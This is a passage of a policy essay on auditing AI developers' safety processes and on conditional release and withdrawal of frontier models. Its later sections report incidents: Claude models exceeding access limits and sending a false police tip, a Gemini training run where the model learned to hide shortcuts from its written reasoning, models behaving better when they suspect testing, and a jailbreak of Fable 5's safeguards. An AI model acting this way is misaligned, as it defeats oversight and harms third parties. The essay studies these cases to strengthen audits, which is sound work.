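The wording mentions performing an audit but not passing one, so an audit could also help the injured person. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer isn't monitoring its model for attempts to break into other computers, the developer does nothing, and in June the model breaks into a hospital's network. The report would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A developer might avoid audits for this reason, since the law lets it operate without them.

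The final law is still better than the presumption, which would have let a certifier with no track record shift the burden of proof onto people who had no part in choosing that certifier. A presumption might be reasonable later, once there is evidence that certified developers cause less harm than others. Medtronic's catheter received much stronger protection, but only after passing a government agency's most demanding review.

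### Following a framework and having a good one

A developer can follow a poor framework perfectly, so someone other than the compliance auditor has to judge whether the framework is adequate. For example, if the framework calls for a single test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, an auditor who checks compliance has to pass any developer that runs that test, even if one test is not enough.

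The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a proposed federal law, would separately require a developer to follow its framework and to obtain a judgement on whether the framework is adequate. Judging compliance requires access to records and people, while judging adequacy also requires a view on how much risk is acceptable. If an auditor reported only an overall pass, readers couldn't tell which of the two questions it had answered. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

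Anthropic proposed a similar division in June 2026, according to a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator agreed with the developer's risk estimate. Publishing any disagreement would be useful because it would inform readers even if no law set a pass mark.

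### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. It describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that sees both sets of reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it isn't legally binding and includes no penalties. The accord also doesn't state who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor should test, or whether anyone has to publish the results.

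According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies settle the standards for the audit. An early start may help if the auditors can criticise the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard should not judge whether it is adequate.

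The accord is voluntary but may have some legal force. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. It also asks whether a company that passes its audit can expect the government to leave it alone. The accord does not settle that question, and it does not bind a new developer that never signed it.

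### The schemes compared

The table covers SB 53, California's new audit laws, the EU's rules and the White House accord.

| Question | SB 53 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU rules and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | No auditor required | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, if the code calls for an outside evaluation | The developer |
| What does the auditor judge? | Nothing | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model's most serious risks | Whether internal controls work |
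| Against which standard? | The developer's own framework | State law, using methods the auditor chooses | The Act, the code and the developer's own risk limits | Standards the companies have yet to adopt |
| Before or after release? | The developer reports at release | Whenever the developer chooses | Mainly before | During training and after release |
| What follows from failure? | A penalty for breaking the framework | No automatic penalty | Possible fines or withdrawal if the developer breaks the Act | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
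| What legal benefit does a pass bring? | None | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | Following the code helps show compliance | None stated |

The developer chooses the auditor in every scheme that has one. At Diablo Canyon the owner also proposed its own verifier, but the NRC had to approve both the firm and its plan. None of the schemes in the table gives a regulator the power to approve the auditor or its plan.

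### Certifiers without a track record

The people who would certify AI developers have hardly any track record of their own. Some have tested models for years, but that is different from auditing a whole company, and few of their judgements have been clearly tested. People usually discover an auditor's mistake only if something goes wrong or another auditor repeats the work.

Auditors will also gain experience slowly. If each of the accord's six signatories has one audit a year, it will take five years to reach 30 audits, and several auditing firms may split them. By then, the audit methods will probably have changed because the models will have changed.

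California plans to judge IVOs on their qualifications and proposed methods, then suspend those that perform badly. This is conditional approval of the certifier, and it relies on a prediction, as the NRC's construction permits did. IVOs will have to report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what later happened at the developers they assessed. Without that information, the state will struggle to tell a good IVO from a lenient one. The June 2026 version of the bill allowed pilot programmes to test whether the audit standards worked, but the final law doesn't mention pilots.

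The EU's code directs developers to look for qualified evaluators and to be more cautious if they find none. This at least acknowledges the shortage of evaluators, but the developer decides how much more cautious to be. The White House accord leaves the whole problem to the companies.

A regulator could get some evidence in advance by giving each applicant a set of company records with known faults and counting how many the applicant finds, much as a set of welds with known flaws would have tested the inspectors at Byron. Finding all ten of ten faults would show only that the applicant misses fewer than about 26 percent of such faults, with 95 percent confidence. Finding 30 out of 30 would lower that figure to about 10 percent. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, but the test would expose a firm with good credentials but little skill.

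BSA, a trade group for software companies, drew a different conclusion from the shortage of experience. It argued that SB 813 risked favouring particular methods too early, and that policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to regulate the verifiers. The concern about methods is reasonable, and is a reason to keep them easy to change. But waiting also has a drawback, because auditors gain experience only by auditing, and the accord's signatories are hiring them this month regardless.

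### The case for a licensed market

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies law and AI, has argued for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that got poor results.

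Private certification would spare the government from writing detailed technical rules for a technology that may change before the rules take effect. A private firm can also pay engineers more than a state agency can, and can rewrite a test in a week. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs) for similar reasons.

But SB 813 enacts only part of this idea. Developers don't have to buy IVOs' services, so the market may have few customers. The state also hasn't set a result for IVOs to achieve, so they could end up competing on price and convenience.

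In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency proposed to fill both gaps, after taking advice from Hadfield and three other experts. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would need licences and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve all of this. The proposals also include powers over the release and emergency shutdown of models.

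### Developers hiring their own referees

Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). An auditor can also depend on a developer for computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in AI processing credits METR used to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

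SB 813's ban on paying by result doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can choose someone else next year. Suppose an audit earns $2 million a year, the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, and a failing report has a 50 percent chance of ending the relationship. The report would cost the auditor an expected $5 million in future fees. A firm with many clients and a valuable reputation might accept that loss, but a new firm with one large client might not survive losing that client.

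A developer could also try several auditors and use only the most favourable report. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of passing a weak framework and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of five passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer. Requiring every auditor to send its findings to the state would make trying several auditors much less useful.

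The November proposals suggest that state officials could assign auditors to developers. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the developer, and the developer couldn't shop around, though it could still pay for the audit. The state would need to know which auditors are suited to which work, and it might assign a poor one. But the evidence from PIP's breast implants suggests that a certifier chosen and paid by the manufacturer can miss a great deal for years.

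Cato opposes licensing auditors and prefers to let developers choose them freely, because it thinks government licensing tends to bring its own problems. A licence can keep out good newcomers if established firms help write the requirements. This could happen in California, since SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Free choice would be easier to defend if the audit reports were public, since a developer with a lenient auditor would then at least have to show people the result.

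### Insurers and government reviewers

An alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer that misses a fault may have to pay for the damage, so it has a stronger reason to look for faults than an auditor paid a flat fee. It can also adjust the premium to how careful the developer is, which allows finer distinctions than a pass or a fail.

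Insurers have less reason to demand safeguards against the worst accidents because they limit how much they will pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage and the policy covers $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's share is only $5 million, so it has little reason to demand a $20 million safeguard, even though the safeguard would be worth the money. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and a new kind of AI accident has none. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than to the disasters that frontier AI laws mainly address.

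The government could instead review developers itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier AI should be regulated much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse a release. He still wanted qualified third parties to do the testing. A proposed California ballot measure would go further by having a new state commission regulate frontier companies directly (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

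A government reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for income, can use classified information about weapons, and can order a company to hand over records, but it may lack the staff to use those powers. The NRC could inspect only a small part of each reactor's construction, and the FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees. A government that can't hire enough experts will probably depend on outside auditors for much of the work. It can still choose those auditors and set the standard, which takes far fewer people than doing the audits.

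## Auditing an AI developer's safety process

The first step in an audit is to define the exact claim it will test, regardless of who hires the auditor. The claim that a developer takes safety seriously is too vague to check, but an auditor can check whether the developer followed version 3 of its safety framework every time it released a model in 2026, because that claim specifies the period, the rules and the decisions.

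A claim about risk needs similar limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the same conclusion would cover future models within a stated scope. That part is harder to test because an auditor can't examine a model that the developer hasn't trained.

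The two sides should write the claim down before the auditor opens any records. Otherwise the developer can narrow it after a bad result.

### Four questions about a process

The proposed FRONTIER Act distinguishes between following a framework and having an adequate one. For a full audit, auditors also need to check whether the published process exists in practice and whether it works, since people can faithfully follow an ineffective process.

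| Question | Main evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a process? | The written policy and the names of the people responsible | The framework promises a test for biological weapons knowledge, but nobody has worked out how to run it. |
| Did people follow it? | Release-decision files, training and evaluation logs, interviews | The company released the model before the test had finished. |
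| Does it work? | Repeated tests, incident records | Staff ran the test correctly, but it missed an ability that outsiders soon found. |
| Is it enough? | The developer's risk estimate and outside judgements of acceptable risk | The test works, but the framework allows release at a level of risk that the public would reject. |

### From the written policy to repeated tests

The auditor starts with the written policy, including all earlier versions and the date each version took effect. If the developer loosened a rule in June, a release in May had to meet the stricter rule.

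The auditor next examines the release-decision files, which should identify the exact model version, the test results the decision-makers had, who approved the release and who objected. They need the original files with their editing history, because a summary prepared for the audit may leave out the objections.

Auditors can check whether the files are accurate by comparing them with training and evaluation logs. Computers create most of these logs automatically, so they are harder to alter afterwards than a memo. If a test is recorded in a file as finished before release, the log should show that the same version of the model had finished it by then. Sometimes public dates are enough to reveal a problem. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, as Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

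Interviews work best after the auditor has read the documents and can ask about specific gaps. The people who ran the tests should be able to speak without their managers present. One useful question is when someone last delayed a release because of a safety result, since the auditor should be able to check the answer against written records.

Finally, the auditor repeats some of the tests. To do this, the auditor needs access to the model as customers use it and, to test its underlying abilities, a version without the outer safeguards. The auditor should also design some new tests, because a developer can train a model to do well on familiar ones.

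### Twelve release decisions

Suppose a developer made 12 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in one of them. An auditor who reads the files for six of those decisions, chosen at random, has a 50 percent chance of finding the violation. Even reading the files for 11 would leave an 8 percent chance of missing it.

Six clean files are also weak evidence about the other six. If the developer had broken its rules in three of the year's twelve decisions, a random sample of six would miss all three breaches about 9 percent of the time. If there had been four breaches, the sample would miss them all about 3 percent of the time. The auditor could therefore be 95 percent confident only that the developer broke its rules in no more than three decisions.

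Sampling makes sense for 100,000 weld records because nobody can read them all. If there are only 12 release files and each takes two days, reading all of them takes 24 days, compared with 12 days for half of them. The extra 12 days are worth spending to be certain about the files. If one file is an exception, the report should give the result as 11 out of 12 and explain what happened, because a signature missing while someone was on leave calls for a different remedy from a manager overruling the safety team.

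The auditor also has to check that there were only 12 decisions. PIP's certifier could have compared gel purchases with implant sales. An AI auditor can compare the files with the models on sale and the company's records of computing use, and the company should explain any large training run that matches no file. The list should include decisions to use a model inside the company, since employees may work with it for months before the public can.

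There are too many test transcripts for anyone to read them all. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million of them for cases where a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If ten transcripts out of 481 million showed serious misbehaviour, a random sample of a million would contain none of the ten about 98 percent of the time. Software therefore has to search the whole collection, and the auditor then has to test whether the software detects misbehaviour.

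### When nobody kept the record

If the file for a decision is missing, the auditor should report that decision as unverified. If the auditor omitted it, a developer with 11 good decisions and one unknown would receive a perfect score.

The auditor can look for records from the time of the decision, such as emails, chat messages and automatic logs from the computers that ran the tests. People can also write down what they remember. The auditor should interview them separately, and should label their statements as recollections because a file created during the audit is not a record of the decision.

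The developer may be able to run a missing test on the same version of a model years later, if it saved the model and the instructions, filters and test software that went with it. At Byron, by contrast, reinspectors could not reach the soil under a finished building.

A good result from a repeated test shows that the model would probably have passed, but not that anyone knew this when they approved the release. The developer therefore still broke any rule that required the test before approval. If nobody can repeat the test, the auditor should find out how much the decision depended on the test and whether other records from the same team are missing.

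### Assurance levels and access

An auditor's access limits how strong its conclusions can be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best practice in AI as of January 2026, when the proposal appeared. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, such as PIP's concealment of its silicone. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

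The auditor may need access to staff, the model's internals, training processes, governance records, and records of how the company divides its computing power, depending on the level of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. For example, an AI agent that writes code for the company might sabotage its safety research.

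Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders so much information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they got no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. AI could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but then the auditor has to trust the summary.

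Several of the proposal's authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider use of audits. The proposal recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

### The outside reviews of 2025 and 2026

Much of the outside work in 2025 tested models instead of companies. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. Apollo found more strategic deception in that version than in any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic changed the model further before release, so the finding did not directly apply to the version customers used. Government institutes in the US and Britain also tested the model.

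Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that year. Anthropic said each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters for the other. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work well with Anthropic's testing tools. Neither exercise examined how a company decides to release a model.

In October 2025 METR began reviewing Anthropic's own arguments about risk. It saw redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report on Opus 4 and 4.1, and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Reviewing a developer's argument is easier than building an independent case from raw evidence, because the developer has already chosen most of the evidence and structured the argument.

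In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several weak steps in the report's reasoning and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on a track record that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

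Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said it had concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An audit limited to public releases would not have covered this risk.

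METR conducted its most detailed study of one company at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews and a review of data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

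The study also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. An auditor with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

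This mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. If informed readers can disagree about whether a developer has crossed a threshold, an auditor will struggle to decide whether the developer followed the rule attached to that threshold.

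### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

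The reason is plausible, but Anthropic still decides which evidence outsiders may see. A regulator could read the full report without publishing it. At Diablo Canyon, Teledyne reported to the regulator, the NRC, as well as to the plant's owner, PG&E, so PG&E did not control what the NRC learned.

Anthropic's control over publication has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious.

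On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company laptops and office space, and that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

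In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He has a point about scale. METR's eleven-week study took roughly 1,100 hours and focused on one question, while the four trial audits in the NRC's 1984 reactor study took at least 4,000 hours each and still left gaps. Six people working all year could do much more, but they would have to choose their subjects carefully.

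### Incidents missing from the records

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

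In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. An auditor who read the company's incident log in August would have found no entry for the tip, even though the police already had it. The absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone has searched for unrecorded ones.

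The tip also shows that people can follow a process that doesn't work. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. An auditor checking only whether staff had used the approved instructions would have found nothing wrong.

Descriptions of a test can also be inaccurate. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. A record stating that the model worked on the practice copy would have been wrong.

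The more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July had a similar cause. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An auditor could have discovered this by trying to open a website from inside the test environment, but not by reading the test plan.

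Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and at first found three incidents, the earliest from April. A later search found a fourth, from January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened. METR has agreed to investigate all four. With delays this long, an auditor should treat a clean incident record for the last few months as provisional.

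The company has since restricted live internet access in its internal tests. It also tried its new detection and blocking tools on the cases in the October report, and they blocked every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That was a necessary check, but engineers may have designed the tools with those cases in mind. An auditor would learn more from cases the engineers had never seen.

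### A model that admitted fewer shortcuts

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally made this evidence less reliable. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

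*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An auditor who counted only the words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

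Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. In that second run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts to the same extent.

The case is a reason for auditors to ask for training logs as well as test results. Without the logs, nobody outside Google could tell whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or only mentioning them less often. Auditors also need to inspect the finished work, for example by checking whether a program solves the whole problem or only passes the supplied tests.

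Frontier models also often identify their situation as a possible test, which was one of METR's concerns about Opus 4.6. They may behave better in those cases than in ordinary use.

### How quickly a certificate ages

In May 2026, METR published a review of the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) specified that the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to selected organisations in April.

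Models inside the company can change even faster. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A certificate based on an annual audit would have to cover models that did not exist during the audit.

Suppose a developer makes six major changes in a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of undermining something the auditor relied on. The chance that the certificate is still sound at the end of the year is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The developer's safety processes also change. After Anthropic cut off live internet access in October, an auditor's earlier findings about how it ran web-based tests were out of date.

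Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one fails. Under their proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major changes when they happen, and use software to monitor the parts that change constantly.

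A certificate should therefore identify the model versions, the framework version and the cutoff date for the evidence. An expiry date alone is too crude, because a developer might release a very different model the day after the audit, or hardly change anything for a year.

### Does a good process imply a safe model?

The best argument for relying on process is that it is the thing most likely to carry over to the next model. A test result describes one version, but an organisation that looks for its own mistakes and listens to bad news will probably keep doing so. In a 1984 study, NRC staff blamed poor management for the worst failures in reactor construction. Anthropic's incidents also offer some support, because the company found many of the problems by searching its own records. A less careful developer might have searched less and had fewer incidents to report.

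The strongest counterargument is that following a good procedure doesn't yet reliably produce a safe AI model. Unlike an aircraft factory copying an approved design, an AI developer can't predict from the production steps how a new model will behave. Google's misplaced penalty unintentionally changed what a model disclosed, and Anthropic's alignment tests missed misbehaviour that others later noticed. A careful developer can run every required test and still release a dangerous model if the tests can't detect the danger.

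The counterargument is stronger for decisions about releasing a particular model, but a bad process can still be a good reason to refuse. Suppose half of all new models are safe enough to release, and developers with a good process make 90 percent of the safe models but also 60 percent of the unsafe ones. Finding a good process then raises the chance that a developer's model is safe from 50 percent to only 60 percent, while finding a bad process lowers it to 20 percent.

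These percentages are invented, and the real ones may be more favourable to process audits. To estimate the real ones, someone would have to compare many developers' audit results with how their models later behaved. The FDA's pilot with software companies ended without establishing such a link, and there are still too few audits of AI developers to look for one.

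## Releasing AI models under conditions and withdrawing them

A developer with good safety processes can still produce a dangerous model, so someone has to decide who may use each new model and when. In 2026, AI companies and the US government limited several releases to selected users, and in one case the government forced a company to withdraw models three days after their release.

### Two versions of one model

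In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two versions, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who found a small way around them would still get nothing dangerous.

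Anthropic trusted its partners because it knew who they were, and relied on safeguards for everyone else. Both groups used the same underlying model, so the safety of the general release depended on those safeguards.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

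Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The 30 days end with the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the partners then have the model for two weeks before the public does, the public waits about six weeks in all.

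Taking part is voluntary. The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise a compulsory licence. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to sue if the review runs past 30 days.

### The 19-day shutdown

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department used its power over exports, which the executive order's promise about licensing did not limit. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

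The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a standard of recalling models over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

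A short pause was defensible, because officials had evidence that the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models could be bypassed and could not immediately know the extent of the problem. A long pause was harder to justify if Anthropic's test results were correct. Outsiders must rely mostly on the company's account, because it says the government's letter gave no specific details. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

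On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Blocking 99 percent of attempts is less reassuring when someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic believes that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, which helps it notice people who try repeatedly.

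Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack,
- how easily other people could find the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first part. If a scale like this had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about a score. But companies that sell the models should not make the final decision about what score justifies a recall.

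### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

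Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2016 the department's export bureau wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay points out that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on foreigners inside the country don't cover that version. This answer is persuasive for ordinary users, but the government would have a much better case if foreign employees handled the model's weights.

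A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The suit also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law largely protects. A compulsory licence for AI models could face a related objection under the First Amendment, which makes it hard for the government to require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it did not guarantee prompt decisions and prompt court review. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption code, although the court later withdrew that opinion.

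Nobody knows yet how far these cases protect a model's weights or its answers. A court might treat a model that can break into a hospital's network more like a tool than a book. Congress would make a licensing law easier to defend by including short deadlines and a quick appeal.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

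The strongest of the models had not reached the critical level for hacking under OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI restricted the release anyway, so the government's view mattered more than the company's published threshold.

The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, and had good reason to avoid the same treatment.

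### A licence without stated requirements

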